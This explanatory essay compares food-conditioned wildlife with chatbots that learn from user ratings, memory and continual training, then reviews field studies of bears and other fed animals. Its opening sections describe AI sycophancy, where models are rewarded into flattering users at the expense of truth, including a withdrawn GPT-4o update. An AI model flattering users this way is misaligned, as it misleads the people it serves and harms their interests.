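# How casual user rewards in deployment can condition unwanted AI behaviour

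## Food conditioning in animals and learning from users in AI

Food conditioning is when a wild animal learns to look for food from people or in places people use. A camper who throws a crust to a bear near their tent makes the bear a little more likely to approach the next tent. Something similar can happen when a user of an AI chatbot clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply. The company that runs the chatbot stores the click and may train on it, and flattering replies may then become a little more common. The camper and the user usually don't mean to train anything, and they are unlikely to be there when the effect appears.

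Bear managers have dealt for decades with bears that have learned to seek food from people, and they often kill these bears. Research on AI systems that learn from users is much newer and uses different terms, so a comparison has to begin by defining the terms.

### How rewards shape behaviour

In psychology, reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely. B. F. Skinner built an experimental science on this idea in the 1930s, under the name operant conditioning, in which an animal's action becomes more or less frequent depending on what follows it. The crust reinforces the approach to the tent. A rubber slug that makes such approaches rarer is a punishment. *A proposed lexicon of terms and concepts for human–bear management* (Hopkins, Herrero and colleagues, 2010) defines conditioning in much the same way, as learning that comes from receiving a reward or punishment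 for a given response to a given stimulus.

Behaviour that is rewarded only some of the time, which is called intermittent reinforcement, tends to last longer once the rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. *Affective–associative two-process theory*, a paper on that effect, describes intermittent reinforcement as the norm in natural environments. It also sets out one explanation, based on the number of missed rewards rather than failed attempts. Suppose an animal gives up after missing *k* expected rewards. If each visit to a campsite used to yield food with probability *p*, then *n* empty visits amount to *n* × *p* missed rewards, and the animal gives up after about *k* / *p* visits. With *k* at 3, a bear that used to find food on every visit stops after 3 empty ones, while a bear that found food on one visit in ten stops after about 30. These figures are only illustrative,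 but they suggest why it can be so hard to stop bears returning to a campground where most people lock up their food and a few do not.

Extinction is the fading of a learned behaviour once the rewards stop. Despite its name, it does not erase what the animal learned. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes four ways an extinguished behaviour can return: after a break (spontaneous recovery), in a changed setting (renewal), when the old reward reappears without being earned (reinstatement), or when a newer source of reward gets worse (resurgence). For a bear that had stopped visiting a campground for food, the triggers might be the start of a new season, a move to another valley, a spilled cooler and a failed berry crop, respectively.

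Wildlife agencies use narrower terms. In *Changing the narrative on human–bear conflicts by standardizing bear management terms*, Lackey, Telesco and colleagues (2025) reserve "food-conditioned" for a bear that has learned to associate people, their activities, the places they use or their food containers with human food, after getting such food repeatedly and without substantial negative consequence. A habituated bear shows little or no visible reaction to people, and it need not have received food from them. Parks Canada's *Management in Action* says such bears "have lost their wariness" through repeated exposure to the sights, sounds and smell of people.

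An animal can be food-conditioned without being habituated to people, and vice versa. Hopkins and colleagues describe bears in Yellowstone and Great Smoky Mountains national parks that seek human food but avoid humans. They search empty campsites at night for discarded food and leave before anyone sees them. Bears that graze beside the road in the Rocky Mountain parks and ignore the traffic are habituated, but may never have eaten human food. Many bears are both, because an animal at ease near people has more chances to find their food, and an animal that seeks their food soon gets used to them. This overlap led to the phrase "food-habituated", which Hopkins and colleagues want to drop as a contradiction in terms, because habituation is the waning of a response and these bears respond strongly to human food.

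The comparison with AI uses only food conditioning, because only food conditioning needs a reward. The distinction also has a practical use in managing bears. In *Black Bear Behavior and Movements Are Not Definitive Measures*, Hardeman, Vander Zanden and colleagues (2023) caution managers against assuming that any bear near houses is food-conditioned and will keep causing trouble.

### Three routes from users to an AI system

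A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Users' reactions can lead to changes in those weights or in the text that the model receives with each new question. A developer can repeat either process while the product is in use.

Training on ratings and implicit signals changes a model's weights. A rating is a user's deliberate verdict on a reply, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An implicit signal is a user action from which the developer infers how satisfied the user is, such as keeping a suggested edit or sending an annoyed follow-up. To train on either, the developer turns it into a reward signal, a number that training is designed to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Engineers have the model write responses to a prompt, score them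 with the reward signals, then adjust the weights so that higher-scoring responses become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover users' approval and whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour. How much each signal counts affects how the finished model behaves.

Ratings can also affect the later decision about which model to release, even if nobody trained on those particular ratings. Before a release, the company tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals, among other measures.

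According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a reply allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates a reply from Claude, the company keeps the entire conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's ID before using it, and may train on it.

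The effect reaches everyone who uses the updated model, including people who never rated anything. It is usually slow. In the year after launching GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it, so weeks or months might pass before a click contributed to a change, if it ever did. The effect also has no equivalent of extinction, the fading of a conditioned behaviour when rewards stop. If every user stopped praising flattery, a model with fixed weights would keep flattering as before until someone trained or replaced it.

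Memory is text saved from earlier sessions that the software gives to the model again later, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes two kinds in ChatGPT. Saved memories are details that a user has explicitly asked the system to keep, such as a name or a dietary preference. The system can also draw on past chats without being asked, so someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get Thai suggestions when asking about lunch. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a process it calls "dreaming", which goes through the chat history in the background and curates memories from it.

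Memory can change a model's behaviour without any reward signal. If a user responds warmly to praise and a note of this is saved to memory, the note will be in the model's context in the next conversation, and the model will probably praise the user again. The effect is limited to that user or, if the memory belongs to an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence), to the agent and whoever relies on its work. It can begin in the next session. Removing it may take longer because, according to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and the same information may also be in a memory summary, an uploaded file or a connected app.

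Continual learning means updating a system's weights or memory after release, based on its use. ChatGPT's dreaming is an example of updating memory. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor releases a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with it, and condenses them into reward signals. It then adjusts the weights, tests the new version to make sure nothing important has got worse, and releases it. One round takes about five hours. Cursor tracks figures such as how often the model's edits stay in the user's code and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up.

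A technical reason for the hurry is that this kind of training works best on reactions to the current version of the model, since reactions to an older version may concern behaviour that the current one no longer shows. For Tab, a model that suggests code while people type, Cursor reported needing only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The new weights go to the model's users in general, although Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations, in which case an update would affect more than one user but not all of them.

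Saved memories can also be used in training. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use them, as well as chats, to improve its models if a user has the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. A note saved for one person's convenience can then affect the model that everyone uses.

### What the comparison claims

Setting the bear beside the chatbot involves three claims, and each could turn out to be true of one and false of the other.

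In both cases, the reward comes from many people who do not coordinate. *Predator or provider?*, a paper on how wild animals respond to mixed messages from people, notes that humans, unlike other predators, vary widely in how they behave towards animals. The same bear may meet a hunter, a photographer and a camper who feeds it. Ratings likewise come from strangers with different standards, none of whom sees the combined ratings. But a bear gets its food directly from the feeder, while ratings pass through a company that chooses which of them to count and how heavily. This gives the company more control over what the AI learns than anyone at a campground has over what the bear learns.

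Another claim is that the harm comes later and falls partly on others. A camper who feeds a bear gets a photograph and drives home, but the next campers meet a bolder bear, which may be killed as a result. With AI, the harm is mostly sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. The user who rewarded the sycophancy may well be among those harmed, for instance when a business plan that the chatbot praised goes wrong. If the rewards change the model's weights, people who would have preferred a blunt answer may be harmed too, as with a GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. The claim fits memory less well, because memory mostly affects the user whose reactions shaped it.

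The remaining claim, that removal is the only fix, is the most doubtful of the three. Hardeman and colleagues describe a traditional view among wildlife managers that animals that repeatedly cause problems should be killed or translocated, meaning captured and released elsewhere, normally outside their home range. The nearest AI equivalent is a rollback, in which a company replaces a deployed model with an earlier checkpoint. Bear managers have other tools. They can lock up the food, haze a bear by driving it off with noise or rubber projectiles when it turns up, or attempt aversive conditioning. Lackey and colleagues distinguish aversive conditioning from hazing because it requires people to apply the deterrents continually and consistently, so that the animal learns from them. Field trials can test whether these tools work on an animal that already expects food.

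Lackey and colleagues give another reason not to treat removal as the cure. Calling an animal a "problem bear" or a "nuisance bear" blames it and leaves out the people who supplied the food. The public may then conclude that removing the bear will solve the problem, even though the unlocked bin is still there for the next one. A company that withdrew a flattering model and trained its successor on the same reward signal would be making a similar mistake.

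The comparison between animals and AI systems concerns how behaviour is learned. It requires only that users' responses make some behaviours more likely afterwards, which can happen in a system without an animal's mind, feelings or wants. A thumbs-up can therefore act as a reward even though it does not nourish a language model the way the crust feeds a hungry bear.

### Earlier comparisons with animal training

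Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind these weight updates, drew on behaviourist psychology from the start. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience of training rats and mice, tries to apply lessons from animal training more practically and makes six suggestions to AI developers. They should start training for good conduct early, while the model is still unformed. They should mark the exact point where a reply goes right or wrong, as a dog trainer does with a clicker, instead of rating the whole reply. After an error, they should show the model a better response and let it try again. They should also vary the settings so that the lesson carries over to new ones, and teach contrasts between similar cues so that it does not carry over too far.

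The sixth suggestion concerns extinction. A puppy that has learned not to jump up on people will start again in a home where nobody enforces the rule, and one stolen Thanksgiving turkey may undo years of scolding at the dinner table. For models that keep learning from individual users, the neuroscientist proposes building each adjustable weight from three parts:

weight = value at release + short-term change + long-term change

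The short-term part would respond quickly to a user's feedback and soon decay to zero, while the long-term part would change and decay slowly. The value at release would stay fixed so that no user could fully override the original training.

The essay is mainly about deliberate training by people who know what behaviour they want. Its first version also assumed that a model's weights keep changing after release in response to each user's feedback. Readers pointed out that this was not common practice, and the neuroscientist corrected the text to say that weights are generally fixed at deployment. Composer is already a partial exception, since its weights change after release in response to users' reactions, though for all users together rather than separately for each.

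## What happens to animals that many people feed

Most research on fed wildlife is observational. Researchers record what animals do where people leave or offer food, without choosing which animals get it. Such studies can show how long harm takes to appear, who suffers it and how a habit spreads, but they provide weaker evidence about causes.

### Christina Lake

Christina Lake is a tourist town in the interior of British Columbia with fewer than 1,000 permanent residents. In August 2010, police raided a suspected marijuana farm nearby and found more than 20 docile black bears. A resident had been feeding them dog food for years, reportedly for more than two decades. In *Local Attitudes towards Bear Management after Illegal Feeding and Problem Bear Activity*, Dubois and Fraser (2013) examined the aftermath using official figures and two telephone surveys of the town.

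Feeding bears is illegal in the province, and provincial policy favours killing food-conditioned bears over relocating them. But it was late summer, a court case was pending and the story had reached newspapers abroad. Officials let the resident keep feeding the bears until they hibernated, with more fruit and vegetables, and required the feeding to stop after that. In February 2011, before the bears emerged, interviewers surveyed 159 households. Most respondents expected the bears to return to the property, find no food and look for human food elsewhere. Two-thirds wanted the authorities to trap and relocate the bears, and 70% opposed killing them.

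That summer and autumn, bears around Christina Lake broke into homes and vehicles. Conservation officers received 260 complaints, compared with 33 in an average year and a previous high of 56. They killed 24 bears, when the previous high there was 4 in a year. Eighteen were large males, which is unusual because officers mostly kill two- and three-year-olds and orphaned young. Meanwhile, the resident had started feeding bears again.

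About ten years earlier, a number of food-conditioned bears from the same property had died in the same circumstances, as several townspeople recalled and government officials confirmed. Many neighbours had known about the recent feeding long before the police raid. They told interviewers about the large amounts of dog food that the feeders bought, and about bears following them into town. Yet they had not reported it, and many considered the feeders misguided but generous. In the first survey, 78% of households wanted the feeders held accountable in some way and 17% opposed any penalty. Opinions on penalties changed little after the 24 bears died.

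The feeders had years of close contact with the bears, but the feeding harmed their neighbours and the bears themselves. Among households that answered both surveys, the share with negative feelings about seeing bears in the area rose from 17% to 44%. People who lived within 5 km of the property felt worse about bears than people who lived at least 10 km away.

The delay may have occurred because the bears had less need to look for food elsewhere while the dog food kept coming. A few residents remarked that the feeding had gone on for years without incident, and the trouble came after officials ordered it to stop. *A Framework to Evaluate Wildlife Feeding* (Dubois and Fraser, 2013) notes that when people stop feeding highly food-conditioned animals, they can become more stressed and aggressive as food runs short. If that happened here, the years without incident did not show that the feeding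 was safe.

Nobody confirmed, however, that the 24 dead bears were the ones from the property. In 2010 the local landfill, where people had often seen bears, became a transfer station, so other bears probably lost a regular source of food at about the same time. Just over half the people in the second survey were unsure which bears the officers had killed. Dubois and Fraser point out that marking the fed bears in autumn 2010, or checking the dead bears' stomachs for dog food, might have shown whether they were the same animals. Bears from either place would have been accustomed to human food, so the case still illustrates what can happen when such food disappears, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of one household.

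### How cubs come to seek human food

If a bear's cubs learn from it to eat human food, the habit may continue after the bear dies. Mazur and Seher (2008), in *Socially learned foraging behaviour in wild black bears, Ursus americanus*, studied bears in Sequoia and Yosemite national parks from 1995 to 2006. They recorded whether mothers raised their cubs in the wild or on human food in developed areas, and how the young bears later fed. Of 20 cubs that wild mothers raised in the wild, 18 were still living on wild food at the end of their second year. Food-conditioned mothers had 79 cubs and also raised some of them in the wild.

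| Mother | Where she raised the cubs | Cubs | Cubs that later used human food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | In the wild | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Food-conditioned | In the wild | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Food-conditioned | On human food | 48 | 39 (81%) |

The case that cubs learn to seek human food rests on the 79 cubs of food-conditioned mothers. Those raised in the wild turned out almost like the cubs of wild mothers, whereas if the tendency were inherited, they should have sought human food wherever they grew up. Mazur and Seher conclude that where a cub grew up mattered more than whether its mother was food-conditioned.

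This does not prove that cubs copy their mothers, because a cub raised around campsites could also find the food by itself. Genetic studies have tried to separate these possibilities, with mixed results. *Use of genetics to investigate socially learned foraging behavior* (Hopkins, 2013) compared how closely pairs of Yosemite bears were related with how they fed. The results suggested that bears mainly learned to eat human food from their mothers, though some discovered it on their own. They did not support genetic inheritance. An earlier study, *Using genetic relatedness to investigate the development of conflict behavior*, covered 116 black bears from Yosemite and the Lake Tahoe Basin and found little evidence that food-conditioned behaviour runs in families. But it included only nine mother-offspring pairs, too few to rule out much. According to USGS's *Nature vs. Nurture*, grizzlies whose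 mothers have a history of conflict with people are more likely to get into conflicts themselves.

The disagreement matters to park managers because, if mothers pass the habit on, keeping one female away from human food could keep several later bears from learning it. If each bear finds the food for itself, only putting the food out of reach helps.

### Food that nobody meant to give

Dubois and Fraser write that most incidents with problem black bears happen because bears can get at garbage, fruit trees and other attractants. Deliberate feeding like that at Christina Lake is a less common cause.

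Smith, MacFarland and colleagues (2025), in *The Intentional and Unintentional Human Food Subsidy Landscape for a Large Carnivore*, estimated how much of each kind of food black bears eat in Wisconsin. They baited enclosures with peanut butter, collected the hair that visiting bears left on the barbed wire, and analysed hair from 183 locations. Foods differ in their proportions of heavier and lighter carbon and nitrogen atoms, and these differences show up in the hair of an animal that eats them. Hair collected in May and June 2019 reflected what the bears had eaten the year before.

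Natural food made up an average of 60% of the diet. Another 32% was food that people had provided unintentionally, such as corn crops and food waste. Only 7% was food that people had put out on purpose. This was hunters' bait, typically sweet things like doughnuts, cookies and trail mix. Wisconsin allows baiting from mid-April to early October. The estimate for unintentional food is fairly precise, with a 95% credible interval (a range that probably contains the true value) of 27% to 38%. The estimate for bait is less precise, with an interval of 0% to 25%.

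Counties where bears ate more of the food that people provide unintentionally, such as corn and garbage, also had more complaints about bears. The evidence for this link is only suggestive, because the interval for its size includes zero. Bait consumption showed no such link. Location may explain the difference, since bears ate the most bait in areas with a lot of connected public land, while corn and garbage bring them close to farms and houses.

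Smith and colleagues combined corn and food waste because their method could not distinguish them, so their 32% does not show how much is garbage. They also warn that if their bait samples contained too few corn products, they would have underestimated bait and overestimated unintentional food. Earlier work in northern Wisconsin found that bait could supply more than 40% of a single bear's diet. If the statewide averages are roughly right, though, persuading people to stop putting food out for bears would leave most of the human food in place. The nearest AI counterpart to spilled garbage is the implicit signal, which users give without meaning to rate anything.

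Gál, Dobos and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tolerance in Romanian Brown Bears (Ursus arctos)*, studied accidental feeding in the Romanian town of Băile Tușnad. They used the town's surveillance cameras to watch two groups of garbage containers for a year from October 2021. They identified eight brown bears individually and recorded 211 detections. Over successive visits, the bears hesitated less before going in among the containers, spent less time looking around for danger and spent more time eating, although their total time at the site did not clearly increase.

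The town already kept each waste container in a bear-proof metal case and each group of containers inside an electric fence. But people left the fence off on 83% of days at one site and 60% at the other, and at the first site nobody switched it on until May, when bears were already coming into town. Waste also piled up beside the containers between weekly collections, and garbage lay in view on 45% of days at one site and 35% at the other. The reinforcement was therefore intermittent, which may have made the habit more persistent. Many small lapses by different people had the same effect as one resident feeding the bears.

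One female bear, known as Rozi, had been visiting the town since at least 2018. After she was removed, her two orphaned cubs continued to feed on the garbage, which was still accessible.

The sample was small, with eight bears in one town. The bears still feared people. In nine encounters, they fled seven times and made two bluff charges, in which a bear runs at someone but stops short. Gál and colleagues conclude that the bears were growing more tolerant of the town but were not truly habituated to people.

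### Learning what pays

Long-tailed macaques around the Uluwatu temple in Bali have learned to steal visitors' belongings and return them in exchange for food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed them on 273 days in 2015 and 2016, in a population of about 333 monkeys. A monkey watches a visitor, approaches, grabs something and steps aside. Then someone, usually a member of the temple staff, offers it an egg, a cracker or a small bag of fruit until it gives the object back.

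People tried to trade for stolen empty containers only 8% of the time, but for hats and shoes about 75% of the time, for glasses 91%, and for electronic devices and wallets 99%. Older monkeys' choices reflected these differences. When a visitor carried two objects of different value, adults and subadults (adolescents) usually went for the more valuable one, while juveniles showed no clear preference. Monkeys holding a valuable object also waited for more food before giving it up, and adults more often refused the food they liked least.

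Leca and colleagues argue that the monkeys learn these skills through practice. Juveniles succeeded in 39% of attempted thefts, subadults in 62% and adults in 69%. But the researchers compared monkeys of different ages instead of following the same ones as they grew up, and strength may explain part of the difference, since pulling a sandal off someone's foot takes some force. An experiment with 15 of the monkeys avoided the problem of strength by placing two objects on a tray, one of medium value, such as a hat, and one of high value, such as a phone. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials and subadults in 68. Juveniles did so in 45, which is close to chance.

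Each trade makes sense to the visitor, who gets a phone back, but it also rewards the theft and makes the next visitor more likely to be robbed. The practice probably goes back at least 30 years. Leca and colleagues describe it as specific to this population, but *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* cites reports of it from elsewhere in Bali. By trading for stolen objects, visitors unintentionally taught the monkeys which ones people value most. Researchers have tested whether language models can similarly learn which users are easy to please.

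Individual fallow deer in Dublin's Phoenix Park differ clearly in whether they seek food from people. About 600 of them live there, and the park receives some 10 million visits a year. *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive* reports that most of the deer stay more than 50 metres from people, but about a quarter regularly approach them for food.

Griffin, Haigh and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Artificial selection in human‐wildlife feeding interactions* that visitors who feed deer might unknowingly be breeding more persistent beggars. This could happen if only some deer take food and those deer raise more surviving young. They measured 134 fawns. According to University College Dublin's *Safety risk as feeding wild animals linked to artificial selection* (2022), fawns whose mothers begged consistently were significantly heavier than those whose mothers rarely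 approached visitors. Having heavier fawns could give begging deer an advantage, but the weight difference does not by itself show that the herd is changing over generations.

Faull, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching humans for food is a behavior transmitted from mothers to offspring*, then followed 255 fawns of 146 mothers. Fawns of consistent beggars were more likely to beg. They estimated the heritability of begging, the share of its variation that can be attributed to genes, at 0.35, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. They treat 0.35 as an upper limit because fawns spend their early months with their mothers and could learn begging from them. Separating genes from upbringing would require having some mothers raise other mothers' fawns.

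Begging does not seem to make these deer more likely to be killed. The park limits the herd through annual culls, and *Do human–wildlife interactions predict offspring hiding strategies in peri-urban fallow deer?* reports that the culls kill deer that beg and deer that don't in proportion to their numbers.

Animals that can kill people fare worse. In 2001 dingoes killed a nine-year-old boy on K'gari, then known as Fraser Island, off Queensland. The government ordered a cull of dingoes that had become used to getting food from people, a case that Dubois and Fraser mention in their review of wildlife feeding. The cull does not establish that people had fed the dingoes that attacked the boy, but it harmed dingoes rather than anyone who had fed them.

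The benefits of human food can hide its risks to bears. The Wildlife Society's *Urban areas can be ecological traps for black bears* describes a common impression that bears in towns are larger and have more cubs. But these bears are also more likely to be hit by cars, or to be put down after conflicts with people. Someone who sees a well-fed bear with three cubs in the yard may reasonably think the food is good for it, and may never find out if the bear is later killed.

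### Bold animals and missing records

Animals that take food from people may have been unusually bold before anyone fed them. Faull and colleagues found some evidence of this. They caught fawns, mostly in the first two or three weeks of life, weighed each one in a cloth bag, then opened the bag and timed how long the fawn took to leave. Fawns that stayed longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of boldness, were more likely to beg when older. Heart rate, their other measure of how a fawn coped with handling, did not predict begging.

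Boldness cannot be the full explanation, though. Gál and colleagues compared each Romanian bear's behaviour across repeated visits and found that the bears grew less hesitant. One bear, Pite, was already at ease in the town when the cameras first recorded it, so boldness and repeated visits may both explain behaviour within the same group of animals. Hunger is another possible explanation. Hardeman and colleagues point out that competition between bears, seasonal changes in food and the need to fatten up can all drive bears into developed areas despite the risks.

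Conflict records also omit most encounters in which nothing goes wrong. In the first Christina Lake survey, 69% of the 159 households (about 110) had seen bears on their property more than once in 2010, yet the whole area normally produced only about 33 complaints a year. Respondents also thought that summer visitors were quicker to complain than locals, so the number of complaints depends partly on who is in town. The jump to 260 complaints is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but smaller differences, like those between Wisconsin counties, are easier to misread.

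The feeding at Christina Lake became widely known only because police were investigating something else. Other people may have fed bears for years without anyone recording it, whether or not the bears came to harm. Dubois and Fraser write that feeding "inevitably leads to poor outcomes for the animals", but a single case cannot support a claim that general. To estimate how often feeding ends badly, researchers would need to follow animals from before they are first fed, as the Dublin team does with its tagged fawns. They would also need to change how people treat a food-conditioned animal to find out whether it can recover.

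## Field trials of ways to stop or reverse food conditioning

Colorado has a two-strike rule for bears. Wildlife officers tag and relocate a bear the first time they catch it in a conflict with people and kill it the second time, according to Colorado State University. In serious cases they kill it the first time. Officials killed 120 bears in Colorado in 2020 because of such conflicts. The rule makes sense if a bear that has learned to seek human food will never stop while it lives near people.

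Researchers can test the belief that removal is the only fix for food-conditioned bears. If it is true, bears that are not removed should keep coming back for human food, even when people chase them off or lock up the garbage, and removing bears should reduce conflict.

### Driving bears away

*Does Aversive Conditioning Reduce Human–Black Bear Conflict?* (Mazur, 2010) reports a trial of deterrents on about 150 black bears in California's Sequoia National Park from 2002 to 2005. According to Littlewood's short summary of the study, which has the same title, five staff drove bears out of campsites and other places people use, shouting as they threw rocks, fired slingshots and rubber slugs, used pepper spray or chased the bears. They did this 1,050 times over four summers. Staff used 729 of these treatments on 36 bears that were food-conditioned or habituated, about 20 per bear.

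Seven of the 36 bears became habituated only in the final year, too late for Mazur to assess them. Of the other 29, all food-conditioned, 17 gave up the unwanted behaviour, 6 needed continual treatment, and staff killed or relocated 6. Treatment worked best soon after a bear had got human food. Adults responded better than yearlings, and rubber slugs worked slightly better than softer projectiles. Treatment also kept other bears from becoming food-conditioned in the first place.

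These figures do not show how many of the 29 bears would have stopped without treatment, so they are weaker evidence for aversive conditioning than they first appear. They are better evidence against the removal claim, because 17 bears stopped, for whatever reason, without being killed or removed. It is less certain how long the change lasted, since the study covered only four summers.

Beckmann, Lackey and Berger (2004), in *Evaluation of deterrent techniques and dogs to alter behavior*, included an untreated group. Between 1997 and 2002 they trapped 62 bears in urban areas around Lake Tahoe, in Nevada, moved each one between 1 and 75 km from its capture site, and randomly assigned it to one of three groups. They released 21 bears quietly. They pepper-sprayed another 21, shot them with rubber buckshot and a rubber slug, and frightened them with yelling and cracker shells, which explode loudly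 in the air. They treated the last 20 the same way and also had hounds chase them. The team then flew over the area about once a week to see when each bear returned to the urban area where it was caught.

| Time until return | Released quietly | Deterrents | Deterrents and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 31 to 180 days | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 181 to 365 days | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Not back after a year | 0 | 1 | 4 |

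Of the 62 bears, 57 came back, 33 of them within a month. Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the deterrents were not very effective beyond a month. The average time to return was 65 days for bears released quietly, 88 days for those that got deterrents and 154 days for those that also faced dogs. But individual bears took from 1 to 641 days, so the differences between the averages could easily be due to chance.

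A second analysis compared how quickly the bears in each group returned, and did find that deterrents cut the rate of return by more than half. This fits the table, where 16 of the 21 untreated bears were back within a month, compared with 17 of the 41 treated ones. The deterrents probably delayed the bears' return, but few bears stayed away permanently.

*Aversive conditioning increases short-term wariness but does not change habitat use* (Homstol, Raymond and colleagues, 2024) describes a field trial in the resort town of Whistler, British Columbia, in 2007 and 2008. The researchers watched collared bears to find those in conflict with people, then randomly assigned about three of these to treatment for each one left untreated. They followed each treated bear for three to five days and fired rubber bullets, bean bags, paintballs and cracker shells at it when it went for human food or spent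 the day among houses. When no conservation officer was available, they used marbles from a slingshot instead.

To measure wariness, the researchers walked towards each bear and recorded how close they got before it left. Treated bears left at an average of 13.6 metres before the programme and 22.7 metres in the week after it. For untreated bears, the average fell from 20.0 to 14.2 metres. The comparison uses only 14 sets of measurements from treated bears and 8 from untreated ones, with a few bears counted in both years. The untreated bears also started out warier, so in a sample this small, some of the change in both groups may be chance differences evening out. However, other results also suggest that treatment made bears warier. With each extra treatment in the previous 30 days, the odds that a bear would leave when researchers arrived rose by about 5%.

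Some of the bears also heard a whistle before each treatment, so that they could learn to connect the two. The whistle did not help, and bears may even have been less likely to flee after hearing it. Homstol and colleagues suggest that the sound made them curious.

The treated bears did not use roads and housing areas any less. The evidence for this is limited, because it comes from GPS collars on four treated and four untreated bears, over three days before the programme and three days after. Homstol and colleagues also point out that location is a poor measure of conflict. A bear that learned to avoid a public trail by day but slept in thick cover beside it would show no change in the location data.

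### Why the results differ

The three teams defined success differently. Mazur counted a bear as a success if it gave up the unwanted behaviour, even if it still lived near a campground. The Lake Tahoe team counted a bear as a failure the first time the aircraft found it inside the urban area, whether or not it had touched any garbage. Fewer of the Sequoia bears might have counted as successes under the Tahoe definition.

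The timing of treatment also differed. In Sequoia and Whistler, staff treated bears where they were causing trouble. The Tahoe team trapped bears first and used the shotguns and dogs when releasing them, sometimes many kilometres from any garbage, so the bears had less reason to connect the pain with the food. Homstol and colleagues give this gap as a likely reason why treating bears on release tends to be less effective. Repetition may also matter, since the most heavily treated Sequoia bears each received about 20 treatments, whereas the Tahoe team treated each bear on its release.

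The bears also differed. Those at Lake Tahoe fed almost entirely on garbage. In Whistler, some of the treated bears were probably only habituated, and the town had worked for years to keep food away from bears. Homstol and colleagues contrast Whistler with Juneau, Alaska, where treated bears went on causing conflicts, possibly because they could still reach garbage, which would have kept reinforcing them intermittently despite the treatment.

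Captive animals make it easier to test whether past feeding weakens the effect of hazing. Young, Hammill and Breck (2019), in *Interactions with humans shape coyote responses to hazing*, spent five days getting pairs of captive coyotes used to different kinds of visitor. An adult or a child walked past some pairs and hand-fed others, and an adult walked a dog past others still. Then, whenever a coyote came within 1 to 3 metres, the visitor hazed it by shaking a can of coins, yelling and stamping. Coyotes that had only seen an adult walk by needed 78% less hazing than those an adult had hand-fed. Feeding by a child made no clear difference.

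Approaches became rarer as the hazing added up in all the groups, including among the hand-fed coyotes. But the second phase had no unhazed pairs for comparison, so part of the decline may have come from coyotes losing interest. Evidence from wild coyotes is more limited. *Urban coyotes were observed rarely and retreated consistently from assertive approaches* describes a programme in Edmonton, Alberta, in which volunteers patrolled neighbourhoods and hazed the coyotes they met. The coyotes almost always retreated, but the results on whether their behaviour changed afterwards were inconclusive.

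### Bears that went back to wild land

Bears in Aspen, Colorado, changed their behaviour without anyone training them to. For *Stochasticity in Natural Forage Production Affects Use of Urban Areas*, Baruch-Mordo, Wilson and colleagues (2014) caught 50 bears in the town between 2005 and 2010 and added 4 that managers had captured. They fitted bears with GPS collars that recorded their positions every 30 minutes from May to September. They rated each year's crop of acorns, serviceberries and chokecherries, which was poor in 2007 and 2009 and good in the other four years.

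The crop made a large difference in late summer and autumn, when bears fatten up for winter. In poor years, the bears lived in more densely populated areas and became more active at night. In the good years that followed, they moved to the wild land next to the town and went back to feeding by day. One adult female, tracked in 2005 and from 2007 to 2010, centred her range on downtown Aspen in the poor years and on nearby wild land in the good ones.

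The team had enough data to map the ranges of 23 bears and followed them for an average of only 1.8 years each, so it has few complete records of a bear moving into town and out again. The collars recorded only location, not what a bear ate or how it behaved towards people. A bear can visit town at night for fruit or garbage without going near anyone, and a bear on wild land may still walk up to a camper who has food. The study is good evidence that bears can stop using a town, but weaker evidence that they can stop seeking food from people.

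The bears do not seem to have forgotten the town, because they used the densely populated areas again when the wild crop failed again in 2009. This resembles the resurgence of an extinguished behaviour. A quiet year is therefore poor evidence that a bear has lost the habit permanently.

Earlier research at Lake Tahoe had found bears that seemed permanently dependent on human food. Baruch-Mordo and colleagues suspect the difference is due to the landscape. Aspen lies in some of the most productive bear habitat in Colorado, while the Tahoe area is surrounded by large desert basins with little for bears to eat. If they are right, bears can return to wild food only where there is enough of it, which could also help explain why deterrents did so little at Lake Tahoe.

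The team estimated that an Aspen bear had a 68% to 72% chance of surviving a poor year, depending on its age and sex, and an almost 100% chance of surviving a good one. The team recorded six deaths in the area, four of them bears that managers killed over conflicts. Some of these bears might have left town the next year if they had lived. The team warns that removing bears from towns when wild food fails could harm the wider population.

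### Moving and killing bears

In the Aspen study, about 40% of the bears that managers translocated died while away from Aspen. Managers elsewhere killed some over new conflicts; hunters, cars and other bears killed others; and some died of unknown causes. Other translocated bears found their way back. The numbers were small, but they suggest that translocation can lead to a bear's later death without ending the conflict.

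Beckmann and colleagues did nothing to the 21 bears they released quietly except catch, handle and move them, so these bears provide another test of relocation. All 21 returned within a year. Some were moved only a short distance and may never have left their home range, so the result applies less well to long-distance moves. Even so, distance did not predict how soon a bear returned. Homstol and colleagues cite a survey in which 85% of the wildlife agencies that relocated bears to limit conflict considered it ineffective.

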